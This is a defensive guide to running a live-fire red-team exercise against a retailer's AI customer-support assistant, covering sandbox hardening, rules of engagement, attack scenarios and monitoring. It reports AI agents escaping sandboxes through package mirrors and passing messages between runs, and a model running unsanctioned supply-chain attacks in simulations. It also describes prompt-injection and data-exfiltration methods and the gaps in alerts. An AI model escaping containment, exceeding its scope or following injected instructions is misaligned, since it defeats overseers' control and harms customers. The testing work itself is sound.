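Ordinary containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and code that takes over the kernel controls everything on that machine. Hardened sandboxes avoid this either by putting a substitute kernel between the container and the machine's own kernel, or by using virtual machines, each with its own kernel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tested language models on containers with deliberately added weaknesses, including configuration mistakes and kernel flaws, and the models identified and exploited them. This is a reason to use a hardened sandbox. It doesn't mean the same models could break out of a well-configured container, but configuration mistakes are common.

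METR's *Isolation Levels* describes a strict setting that uses a hardened sandbox and prevents a run from starting if it cannot apply all its controls. A blocked run is inconvenient on the day of an exercise, but unnoticed weaker isolation is much worse.

Hardening can also make the copy less like production. The Chromium browser normally confines web pages in its own sandbox, which fails inside one type of virtual machine that METR uses. If the assistant opened links in Chromium and the builders turned off the sandbox to get the browser running, the copy would have a weakness that production lacks. METR suggests a substitute kernel for such cases. Another type of virtual machine greatly slows some work. With its strictest network setting and half a processor, it started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 with the most open setting. If the assistant's software ran that slowly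 in the copy, the blue team would have more time to stop an attack than in production.

### Permitted services as a way out

Every exception to the network rules needs close inspection, and package proxies are the best-known example. OpenAI's research sandboxes were meant to fetch software packages from an internal mirror instead of the public internet. Many runs shared a credential for the mirror, and agents left messages there for agents in other runs without exploiting any flaw. Agents also exploited flaws in the mirror to reach the internet, and they found a new one within days of OpenAI blocking the first set. These escapes are good evidence that a supporting service needs as much protection as the sandbox.

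A live-fire test usually does not need a package mirror, because the builders can install everything in advance and then remove the connection. Inspect has an option that checks that all the necessary images are already on the machine and stops before the first run if one is missing. If the red team insists on downloading tools during the exercise, each run should get its own read-only credential, and the mirror should have no route to the internet.

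Restricting how a sandbox can use a permitted service reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. When a METR evaluation lists the websites that a strict sandbox may reach, the proxy normally lets the sandbox read from them but not upload files. The sandbox can copy code from GitHub, for example, but can't send changes back. METR warns that an agent can still send data out by putting it in the web address of an ordinary request. The proxy logs requests, which may reveal this later, but METR describes the log as best effort and says it can lose records.

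Model suppliers offer web search and code execution tools that run on their own computers and bypass the sandbox's network rules, and METR advises treating these tools as network access. If the retailer's supplier offers web search as an option in each request, an attacker who controls the assistant's software could turn it on. The relay that adds the key can reject requests that include this option.

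The alert feed is also a risk, because sending the copy's alerts to the ordinary security queue puts text written by the red team into a production system. If the security desk uses an AI tool to summarise alerts, an instruction quoted from an attack email might redirect that tool. The feed should run in one direction, and the control team should test the desk's tools with hostile text before connecting the feed.

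OpenAI is rebuilding its research sandboxes on the assumption that attackers may take over any single run, service or machine, including through undiscovered flaws. The new design requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. The sandbox and the wider computing cluster have independent network controls, and further measures are meant to prevent a compromised service from loosening its own limits. The design bars high-risk runs from even indirect internet access, except for a service that supplies stored web content when a task needs it. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services, and developing automated tests to check that the controls still work. In August 2026, it described much of this as work in progress.

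A retailer would not build all that for a refund assistant, but it can have two independent layers of isolation fairly cheaply. One rule on the copy's machines and another in the cloud account's firewall each block outbound traffic, and different people are authorised to change each rule. Under supervision, the builders should switch off each rule in turn and confirm that the other still blocks the traffic, because testing them only together could miss a rule that never worked.

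### Validation before the exercise

Layers of defence don't help if they are set up wrongly. In one set of tests, Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected without Anthropic or its testing partner knowing. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, sets out practices for every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The practices don't bind a retailer that uses a released model with its safeguards on, but most of them suit any exercise with an AI red team.

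By default, evaluations run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox can connect only to the model's API, the interface software uses to call the model, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Partners should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic can make exceptions for evaluations that need the internet, but it first works out with the partner whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the permitted scope. It also asks for clear scope instructions and real-time monitors.

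The builders can start by reading the copy's settings, but a direct test is more convincing because settings can mislead. In Hawk, the main list of allowed websites is empty when a proxy handles the traffic, and the list that applies is in another file. The builders test each machine in the copy by trying to contact a server that the control team runs outside the copy, both by name and by numerical address. They then check that server's log, because a connection that appears to succeed may never have reached it. In one Hawk configuration, a scan shows every port as open because the proxy accepts each connection before it has reached the destination.

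Anthropic also wants partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration without running anything, then tries to escape, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it. In a live-fire test, the model that drives the red team's agents should do this probing. Anthropic recommends probing at length because one failed escape attempt, like one failed injection, proves little, and an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

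Finally, partners should confirm that each task is solvable in principle. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents tend to look for other routes, some of which are out of scope. AISI is adding a similar check after misconfigured instructions led some of its agents to conclude wrongly that they couldn't solve a task within its limits.

This check needs adapting for a defended product, because the retailer hopes the attacks will fail. The builders should switch off the guardrails and use a script, not the model, to send the refund request that the attack is meant to produce. If the dummy company doesn't pay the refund, perhaps because the invented order has the wrong status, the attack could never have succeeded, and a team that skipped this step would wrongly credit the guardrails with stopping it.

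### Markers, snapshots and resets

Planted markers make leaks easier to detect. The builders add an invented customer who has an unusual name and a unique order number and is not involved in any genuine task. If either detail appears in an outgoing email, the assistant has leaked a record. The marker should look like ordinary data, since a customer called "Canary Test" would reveal the test to both the model and the analyst. A simple text search can miss a leak, because an attacker may ask the assistant to spell the name backwards or encode it. The control team should release a few markers on purpose, in plain and altered forms, and make sure its search finds them.

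Markers can also test isolation. In the sandbox-escape benchmark, researchers place one sandbox inside another and hide a secret text in the outer layer, which has no known vulnerabilities. An agent that reports the text has broken out of the inner sandbox, but the outer one still separates it from real systems. The retailer can use the same arrangement for its escape tests. It shows a breakout more clearly than a search for suspicious settings does, because some of the substitute kernel's emulated features look dangerously open but lead nowhere. METR advises judging a breakout by whether the agent reached the host. A third kind of marker is a fake password that gives no access but triggers an alert when anybody tries it. OpenAI is adding such tripwires but has not specified their form.

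Before each attack run, the control team restores a snapshot, or saved state, which has to include more than the obvious databases. The search index may still contain a planted page after someone deletes the page itself. The mail scanner may have blocked the attacker's address during the previous run, and an alert rule limited to firing once an hour may not be ready to fire again. Straiker, which sells AI security products, starts each attempt on its own test system with a fresh virtual machine, storage volume, network identity, credentials and service state. The last three are easy to forget. Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back keys that the team has since revoked, so the team should install new ones after the restore.

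The red team's machines need resetting too. During AISI's tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, one agent left accounts, files and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Restoring a snapshot of the sandbox could not have removed these. Agents may also leave things on the machine that hosts the sandbox. By default, Inspect blocks sandboxes from writing to the host's folders, because an agent with that access could rewrite the configuration file and give the next run more privileges.

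Before a reset, the control team has to save the evidence somewhere that neither side can alter. Inspect normally deletes a run's containers when the task ends, although testers can tell it to keep them. It also cuts very long command output to the last 10 MB by default, without raising an error, so the record of a long attack could lose its opening steps. The team also needs to check the clocks before the reset. One of METR's virtual machines gets no time corrections when it has no network card, and a drift of one minute could reverse the recorded order of an alert and the third refund.

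Nobody can reset the analyst's memory between runs, so only the first run of an attack fairly tests whether an unprepared analyst notices it.

### Readiness checklist for the support assistant

The control team should see the evidence itself before the red team starts. A developer's assurance that an item is finished does not count.

| Item | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Model, system prompt and settings | Script-generated comparison with the release configuration, with a reason and likely effect for each difference |
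| Tools and permissions | Log showing that the assistant's account cannot read a record outside its permissions |
| Guardrails | Correct results for emails just below and just above each threshold |
| Document store and memory | Page count, list of who can add text, and a test note that survives from one conversation to the next |
| Logs and alerts | One test refund traced from email to analyst's screen, with the delay at each step |
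| Customer data and credentials | Clean scan for real records and keys; failed logins to production with every key in the copy |
| Email | Test message held on the internal server and absent from the outside mailbox it was addressed to |
| Payments | Dummy company's record of a $190 refund, refusal of a $201 refund, and no entry at the real company |
| Network | No contact in the outside server's log after attempts from every machine, with each blocking rule tested alone |
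| Permitted services | List giving each service's purpose, what it can reach, who can write to it and which credential each run uses |
| Sandbox | Records of supervised escape attempts, with the marker in the outer layer still unread |
| Attack paths | Log of a scripted request that succeeds with the guardrails off, for each planned attack |
| Markers | Search results that include every marker the control team released on purpose |
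| Reset | Planted page, blocked sender and old keys all gone after a trial reset; evidence from the trial still readable; clocks in agreement |

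## Agreeing the rules and planning the attacks

Once the copy passes these checks, written rules of engagement set out what the red team may do there. NIST offers a template for them in its general testing guide, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). The guide is much older than today's language models, but its planning advice needs little change. AI red teams have often worked without such an agreement. Sinha and colleagues cite critics who found a lack of trust between these teams and the organisations they test, and no clear procedure for reporting flaws.

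### The rules, item by item

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so the testers need written authority from someone entitled to give it, such as the retailer's head of technology. Scarfone and colleagues want outside testers to keep a signed copy of the plan that includes every later change. The retailer can ask an outside firm to accept liability for some of the damage it might cause. Scarfone and colleagues also warn of a conflict of interest when the same person conducts an assessment and has to fix the problems found.

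The rules should list the targets by name: the copy's mailbox, document store, tools, guardrails and logs. Testers should check for themselves that every public internet address on the list belongs to the client, since a single wrong digit could put a stranger's server in scope. Anything not on the list is out of bounds. It also helps to list important exclusions, such as employees' private accounts and the place where the control team keeps its evidence. Each exclusion limits what the test can show. For example, if the red team may not steal an employee's password to edit the document store, the test won't show how easily a criminal could do so.

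On a live system, testers often have to stop just before causing harm. Scarfone and colleagues describe covert tests that end when the testers reach a set level of access, or when their next step could do damage. Most such limits are unnecessary on the copy, where the red team can let the dummy company pay the refund. The remaining restrictions cover whatever the copy shares with the rest of the business. For example, the red team may not telephone the retailer's staff or flood the security desk with hundreds of alerts. Each tester and AI agent gets a separate account, so the log shows who did what. The control team disables these accounts afterwards.

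The authority needs a start date and an end date. Developers leave the copy's configuration alone between those dates, because a guardrail update partway through would split one test of 100 runs into two smaller tests of different systems. The timing of the attacks also matters. If the security desk has four analysts on Tuesday morning and one at 3 a.m. on Sunday, attacks during office hours test the desk when it is best staffed.

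The contact list should include a control-team member who is available whenever attacks are running, a deputy, and out-of-hours numbers for the model supplier and the hosting company. An AI attacker can run all night, so the person on call must be able to switch it off without anyone else's approval.

Anyone in the exercise may call a stop, but only the control team may restart it. The stop conditions should be things that a tired person can check at a glance:

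- a real customer's details appear in the copy;
- traffic leaves the copy;
- the red team touches a system that is not on the list;
- the log of attacks stops recording;
- a real incident needs the same analysts.

The last item to agree is how to record and protect evidence. The red team's machines should record commands automatically, because people forget to take notes when an attack starts to work. The rules should cover who may read the records, where the control team stores them and when it deletes them. An email wording that reliably wins refunds is worth about as much to a fraudster as a stolen password, so it needs similar protection.

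The parties must also agree who reports a flaw in the supplier's model, and when anyone may publish it. As an example of poor coordination, Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models. OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

### Consent from the model supplier and the host

The retailer also needs consent from the companies that run the hosted model and the cloud machines. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a test over somebody else's network may look malicious to the provider's security staff and may break its policies. The provider's own defences might also block some attacks without the testers or the retailer knowing, and the retailer would then wrongly conclude that its guardrails had stopped them.

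Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI providers often do not protect good-faith security research. A letter from the supplier should therefore identify the account, dates, kinds of attack and a contact on each side, and commit the supplier to calling before it suspends anything.

The supplier may also change how the model behaves. OpenAI applies stricter limits on risky cyber requests to accounts it considers higher risk. If a week of hostile emails moved the retailer's account into that group, run 90 would test a more cautious model than run 10, and the attacks would seem to become less effective. Complaints about kettles may never trigger a policy aimed at hacking, but the control team can easily check by repeating a few early runs at the end. The AI attacker should use a different account from the assistant, since the attacker's requests are far more likely to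 look suspicious. It would be a mistake to ask the supplier to exempt the assistant's account from its safeguards, because the production account will have no exemption.

### How much the blue team should know

Scarfone and colleagues distinguish overt tests, which the IT staff know about, from covert tests, which only upper management knows about and has approved. They consider covert tests a better indication of everyday security, but these tests cost more and take longer because the testers must work slowly enough to stay hidden. Covert testers also tend to exploit the simplest weaknesses and leave many others undiscovered.

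Suppose a refund alert normally waits 45 minutes in the queue, but an analyst who knows it is exercise week opens it within five. The attacker takes a $190 refund every ten minutes, starting with the one that raised the alert. By the time an analyst looks, the attacker has taken five refunds, or $950, on an ordinary day, but only one in exercise week. An announced test would therefore measure only the $190 loss. It would probably also overstate false alarms, because an analyst who is looking for attacks will suspect honest customers more often.

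Announcing a run does not change how the assistant, the guardrails or the alert rules behave, so announced runs test them as well as unannounced runs do. The control team can therefore limit secrecy to the few runs that test people. Announced runs can still provide some information about the analysts, because analysts who fail to stop an attack they were expecting are unlikely to do better on a normal day.

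A purple-team session can expose a gap in the telemetry within minutes, such as a log that does not link a refund to the email that caused it, but it can't produce a meaningful detection rate because the defenders already know about the attacks.

The unannounced runs come first, then the announced ones and finally the purple-team session, because analysts can't be made to forget an attack they have seen. The EU's tests of financial firms also begin in secret and move to open cooperation afterwards. The retailer can still tell its security desk, without giving dates, that exercises take place several times a year. This is fairer to the staff, although some may start to dismiss odd alerts as tests.

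### Telling exercise traffic from a real attack

An analyst may mistake the exercise for a real attack and call the police or, worse, mistake a real attack for the exercise and do nothing. Scarfone and colleagues describe organisations that appoint a trusted third party to check whether suspicious activity comes from a test before anyone responds. In a live-fire test, a member of the control team can do this.

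The checker needs a log of attacks that is accurate to the minute. Before each attack, the red team enters the run number, the time, the sending address and the target. When the attacker is an AI agent, software has to make these entries, because the agent may act faster than anyone can type. When an analyst escalates an alert, the checker compares it with the log. If nothing matches, everybody treats the activity as a real attack and the exercise stops.

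If analysts could ask at any time whether an alert was a test, they would ask about every alert. The rules should let them investigate alerts and contain threats as usual, and require them to ask only before a step that affects outsiders, such as calling the police, warning the payment company or writing to customers. The manager who approves those steps either belongs to the control team or knows to phone it.

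The log is harder to fake than a hidden tag in every attack email. A tag would be simpler, but the assistant or the analyst might notice it, and a real intruder who discovered it could copy it. The red team should also send its attacks from addresses that no genuine customer shares. Scarfone and colleagues point out that security staff may block the testers' whole address range, which would also shut out legitimate users.

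The copy's alerts arrive in the ordinary queue without a label, so an analyst who correctly decides to suspend refunds will naturally suspend them on the live system. Real customers would then lose their refunds because of an attack on the copy. The engineer who carries out such orders should know the plan, apply the order to the copy and record the time. If analysts can suspend refunds themselves, the control team has to add a confirmation step before the test. Everyone also needs a code phrase for real events, so that nobody mistakes a message about smoke in the server room for part of the scenario.

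### Human, scripted and AI attackers

Experienced human attackers are good at finding attacks that nobody put in the plan. One might read the refund policy, notice that customers need not return broken glassware, and build a fraud around that. But people are expensive, and by the twentieth run they have learned how the assistant reacts, so their results do not measure a fixed success rate.

A script sends the same attack every time, so it is ideal for comparing the system before and after a fix. But it stops when a guardrail blocks it, whereas a real attacker would keep trying. OpenAI tests its own model GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier testing periods and has automated attackers look for new ones.

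An AI attacker can adapt like a person and start each run with no memory of the last. The clearest recent evidence of its skill comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which published results in December 2026 from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a practice network for attacks) so far. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tests whether models can find and exploit a path through a company network on their own. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

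According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
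| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The network had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

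AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. The evaluation therefore did not test detection, and the model's success is not evidence of stealth. In fifteen hours, a competent security team might have had dozens of chances to notice the model, or it might have gone unseen throughout.

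A company that had tested this network with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have found no way in. The rules of engagement should therefore record the model and version used in the attack, and the retailer should treat a clean result as out of date once a much stronger attacker is available.

A retailer may also be unable to use the attacker that AISI tested. OpenAI reports that, with safeguards on, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The red team may therefore need vetted access or a model with openly available weights. It should count the attacker's refusals separately, because an attack that the attacker refused to write doesn't test the retailer's defences.

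AI attackers can also exceed the limits set for them. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which language models simulated the entire scenario, so no action touched a real system. When AISI prompted GPT-6 Astra to complete a cyber evaluation, the model sometimes attacked the supply chain, meaning the outside software a target depends on. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

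OpenAI, by contrast, reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, since OpenAI used a broad set of alignment tests and AISI tested one temptation. A red-team agent is in much the same position as the model in AISI's simulations, so AISI's result seems the better guide. The rate might be lower with the classifiers that AISI turned off, which are meant to block such activity.

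### Phrasing the limits for an AI attacker

Anthropic wants every prompt for a cyber evaluation to specify the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It also wants the boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access").

If the claim that there is no internet connection is false, an agent that has read it and then gets an answer from a website can conclude either that the claim is wrong or that the website is fake. If it decides the website is fake, attacking it seems harmless. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, the company thinks a false claim of this kind may have led its models to question whether the systems they saw were real. The claim also prohibits nothing, so an agent that finds a connection breaks no rule by using it. The instruction applies whether or not there is a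 connection, and whether or not the website is real.

The retailer should therefore not tell its attacking agent that every customer in the system is invented. It can instead tell the agent to write only to the copy's mailbox, to treat any other system as real, and to stop and report if it reaches one. Only the attacking agent should receive these limits, because the copy would no longer match production if the control team added them to the assistant's prompt.

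The agent must still be isolated, even if it has been given instructions. Anthropic also asks for a monitor that has the same description of the scope and follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the agent goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. In a live-fire test, this monitor should report only to the control team, since the blue team will not see an attacker's reasoning in production.

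### Four scenarios for the support assistant

Qi and colleagues list checks at different points in an agent's work, including filters on what it reads, verification of its plans and permission limits on its actions. A set of scenarios should test several of these checks, because 100 variations on one email would mostly test the email scanner. The retailer plans four scenarios of 25 attack runs each.

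| Scenario | Attacker's starting point | What varies | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in email | An ordinary email account | Place in the message, claimed authority, language | The dummy company pays a refund that the policy forbids |
| Poisoned document | Ability to edit one page or order note | Type of page, subject, how official it looks | The assistant applies the false rule to an innocent customer's request |
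| Another customer's data | A customer account with one order | Impersonation, pretext, disguise of the data in the reply | The planted customer's details leave in any form |
| Repeated refunds | Twenty accounts whose requests pass the guardrails | Pace, amounts, time of day | The dummy company pays more than $570 before refunds stop |

The hidden instructions have to get past the email scanner and then get the assistant to follow them. The control team records which layer stopped each failed attempt, because an attack that the scanner blocks doesn't show how the assistant would have responded.

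A poisoned document avoids the email scanner because the message that triggers the attack comes from an innocent customer. The search software must first select the planted page, and the assistant must then follow the instructions on it. If the search finds the page in 10 of 25 runs and the assistant follows the instructions in 4 of those 10, the attack succeeds in 16% of all runs but in 40% of the runs where the assistant sees the page. An attacker who learned to write pages that the search selects more often could bring the overall rate much closer to 40%. The control team gives the red team editing rights, so this scenario does not measure how hard those rights are to obtain.

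In the data scenario, the attacker may exchange up to six messages with the assistant, since the attacker can often learn from a refusal what to try next. This back-and-forth suits an AI attacker better than a script. The refund guardrail and the $200 limit don't protect against this attack because no money moves.

The repeated refunds test detection and containment. Each run is a campaign of up to twenty refund requests. If the attacker had to obtain each refund by prompt injection, and the injection worked 5% of the time, most runs would end with one payment or none, and the blue team would have no pattern to find. The control team therefore uses a script to submit requests that the guardrails accept. It plans five runs at each of five intervals between requests: 1, 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes. The 25 campaigns would take about a week of continuous running if nobody stopped them.

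Before the counted runs begin, human and AI attackers explore the copy freely, with its alerts disconnected from the security desk. They then choose five attacks for each scenario, and the red team runs each attack five times. For the repeated refunds, the five attacks are the five speeds. The control team randomises the order of the runs so that a gradual change in the hosted model does not affect only one attack.

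Each of the four scenarios is run 25 times, for a total of 100 runs. The first run of each scenario is unannounced. For the next 19, the control team records the outcome and the alerts without involving the desk. The last five are announced. The purple-team session replays a selection afterwards, and these replays do not count towards the 100. Only the first of the four unannounced runs is a complete surprise, because an analyst who catches one attack will probably be more watchful for the others.

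### Why zero successes in 60 runs is not proof

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. One different word early in a reply can lead the model to run a different search and then make a different decision about a refund. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the next will fail.

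Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each run. The chance that it fails in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, testers usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 runs without a success, the true rate could still be about 3/60, or 5%. At that rate, a fraudster who writes once from each of twenty accounts has a 64% chance of at least one refund.

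If all 25 runs fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 12%. If all 100 runs fail, the rule gives 3%, but only for the average of the four scenarios. One scenario could still have a success rate of about 11% if attacks never succeeded in the other three. The rule also applies to the failure rate when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs on Zero Energy, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. This figure comes from the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few runs.

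These limits assume independent runs, but five repetitions of each of five attacks may be far from independent. In the extreme case, each wording either always works or never does, so repeating it adds no information. The 25 runs then count as only five, and the exact limit for the success rate across similar wordings rises from 11% to 45%. Running 25 different wordings once each would test a wider range but could easily miss an attack that works one time in five, so the five-by-five plan is a compromise.

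The retailer would probably do better to start with 25 attempts in each scenario, rather than 60 (240 in total), and decide in advance which scenarios will get 35 more if none of the first 25 succeeds. Stolen customer data is the obvious candidate for the extra attempts, because the retailer can absorb a few wrongful refunds but cannot take back a leaked address.

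## Watching the monitoring while the attack runs

During each run, the control team tracks the attack in the logs and on the analyst's screen to see whether the retailer's staff would have limited the damage.

### What the logs show and what they miss

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry. It records each operation as a timed span, and the spans from one request form a trace. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for model calls, document store searches and tool use. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of 21 August 2026 the project still marked these conventions as in development and had made no official release. Field names may therefore change, and an alert rule that uses an old name could stop working without an error message.

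The text entering and leaving the model is the best evidence of prompt injection. An analyst who reads the kettle email as the assistant received it will see the white text that is invisible when the email is displayed normally. But prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, so OpenTelemetry recommends leaving them out of telemetry unless developers choose to include them. Where privacy rules allow, for example in pre-production, it suggests recording the text in the spans, and in production it suggests keeping the text in separate storage. That difference would distort a live-fire test, because an analyst could find the white text with one click in the copy but might need access to another system in production. The copy should store text the way production does, even though its customers are invented.

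Software may also shorten long messages before recording them, which could cut off the kettle attacker's instruction because it came at the end. Even the full text won't necessarily expose a poisoned document, since a false refund rule can look just like a real one.

OpenTelemetry's list of operations has no entry for a guardrail check. Microsoft's own software library adds a record of what the guardrail checked, whether it allowed or denied it, the reason, and any risk category, severity and score. The library attaches this record to the model or tool call that the guardrail protects. Scores are useful even when the guardrail allows a message. For example, a series of emails scoring 0.75, 0.78 and 0.79 suggests that somebody is probing a threshold of 0.8, though an attack that scores 0.1 would not stand out in this way.

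Microsoft also provides fields for the guardrail's version and for a hash of the text, a short fingerprint calculated from it. Identical hashes from twenty accounts would reveal a mass mailing without anyone storing the emails. But an attacker can avoid a match on an ordinary hash by changing one letter.

Retrieval spans can show which documents the search returned and their relevance scores. They are the quickest way to connect a wrongful refund to a poisoned page, but the list of documents is off by default. The retailer also needs to keep old versions of each page, because a document number alone is weak evidence if the attacker has since restored the original wording.

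Tool spans show that the assistant used the refund tool but omit the arguments and the result by default, so an analyst would see a refund at 10:02 but not the amount or the order. With those details switched on, the log covers every refund the assistant requests, but a fraudulent $190 refund still looks like a genuine one. The conversation identifier, a field that links the spans from one exchange, helps the analyst trace the refund back to the email. OpenTelemetry calls for the identifier to be included when it is readily available, and developers may have to add it themselves.

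Identity and permission events include logins, new keys, changed access rights and edits to the document store. They can reveal a stolen employee password or an unexpected change to the refund policy. They usually don't reveal prompt injection, because the assistant carries out the attacker's request with its own legitimate account. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists several alerts for suspicious access to an AI service, including one for access through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. The retailer's own software calls the model, so a fraudster who only sends email probably won't trigger these alerts. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *AI Threat Protection* rates the Tor alert as providing only partial detection of attackers who hide behind a chain of relays.

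Monitoring outbound traffic can reveal a connection to an unfamiliar server, such as a request to a URL that contains a customer's order number. It is much less useful when the assistant puts another customer's address in an ordinary reply, because the reply goes through the usual mail server.

Cost data are easier to obtain, since OpenTelemetry recommends recording the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in each call. A sudden rise in tokens may indicate automated probing or a "wallet attack", in which someone floods an AI service to run up its owner's bill. Microsoft has separate alerts for many identical requests and for volumes that don't fit past use. Twenty kettle emails among thousands of complaints would hardly change the bill, so they probably wouldn't stand out in cost data.

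### From an event to a blocked refund tool

Detecting and stopping an attack takes several stages. Software logs an event, the log reaches the monitoring system, and a rule or model raises an alert. An analyst then triages the alert and escalates it to someone with authority to act, who contains the attack. A missing log entry and a wrongly dismissed alert can lead to the same loss, so the control team has to record the time and outcome of every stage.

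Microsoft's alert list includes examples of problems early in this chain. The company rates "Anomalous tool invocation" as low severity and access from Tor as high. That may suit many customers, but the retailer's main danger is the refund tool, and analysts who work through alerts by severity might reach the refund alert last. Microsoft also gives the same medium rating to a jailbreak attempt that its filter blocked and one that it detected but let through, although an analyst should open the alert for the unblocked attempt first.

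One alert, still in preview, flags types of sensitive data that an application has not previously included in its replies. It does not fire on new resources for a while because there is no history to compare with. A newly built copy may therefore produce no such alert during the exercise, and a newly launched product would have the same gap in its first days.

Other alerts, those triggered by prompts, rely on the service's content filter, according to Microsoft's *Overview* of its AI threat protection. If the red team switches off the filter to test the model without it, the retailer shouldn't count the missing alerts as failures of the security desk.

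Triage goes faster when the alert contains the evidence. Microsoft lets customers include the suspicious part of a prompt or reply in the alert. This setting has to be the same in the pre-production copy as in production.

Large monitoring centres divide the later stages among several tiers of staff. The first tier sorts alerts and passes likely attacks to more experienced analysts, who investigate further and plan containment. At the retailer, escalation is a phone call to the engineer, which is simple but depends on the engineer being available.

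Teams also need an escalation rule for doubtful cases. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern in a model's reasoning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

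An analyst triaging an alert can usually think of an innocent explanation, and the pause rule guards against the bias this creates. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff linked an alert to an evaluation and advised that the evaluation need not stop. For the retailer, a similar rule would suspend automatic refunds while the analyst is unsure. Honest customers would have to wait for a human to process their refunds, so the rule is practical only if false alarms are fairly rare.

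### Observing without helping

Before each run, the control team compares every machine's clock with one reference clock and records any differences. It also has to decide which timestamp to use. A log may contain both the time of an event and the later time when the monitoring system received it, and an alert may take another minute to appear on the analyst's screen. For emails, the team should use the time the retailer's mail server received the message, because the sender can set the date in the header.

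The red team already logs the time, sender and target of each attack. During the run, it should also log what the attacker sees, such as a refund confirmation. Analysts should estimate in their own report when the attack began. *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (2023) compares the start times in the two teams' reports. If the red team began at 10:00 but the analysts put the start at 10:02, they may have found the refund but not the email that caused it.

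An observer sitting beside the analyst can notice things that no log contains. For example, the analyst may read an alert, decide it is probably a warehouse mistake and move on, or ask a colleague across the desk. The observer writes down actions and times, answers no questions about the attack, and avoids reacting when the analyst gets close to the answer. Interviewing the analyst works best soon after the run and before they see the red team's log, because people who know the outcome tend to remember having suspected it.

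During an unannounced run, an unfamiliar observer would give the exercise away. The retailer can have observers sit with the desk on several ordinary days so that staff get used to them, or it can rely on screen recordings and chat records for these runs and use observers only for the announced ones. Staff should know that their screens and chats are recorded. The recordings also show real customers and incidents, so the control team has to restrict access to them.

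Analysts need a way to report technical faults without asking the observer for help. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019) describes a web page through which blue teams contact the exercise's infrastructure staff. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes a 40-person exercise in which infrastructure staff could help teams in trouble in exchange for penalty points. The retailer doesn't need the penalty, but it should record all such help. If an infrastructure engineer suggests checking the refund log, the run no longer measures unaided detection.

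The retailer can borrow a layout for the observer's sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). For each event in a red-team assessment, CISA (2023) listed the places where defenders should have detected it, the expected response and the reported response. The control team should fill in the expected detection points and responses before the run, so that nobody can adjust them to match the result.

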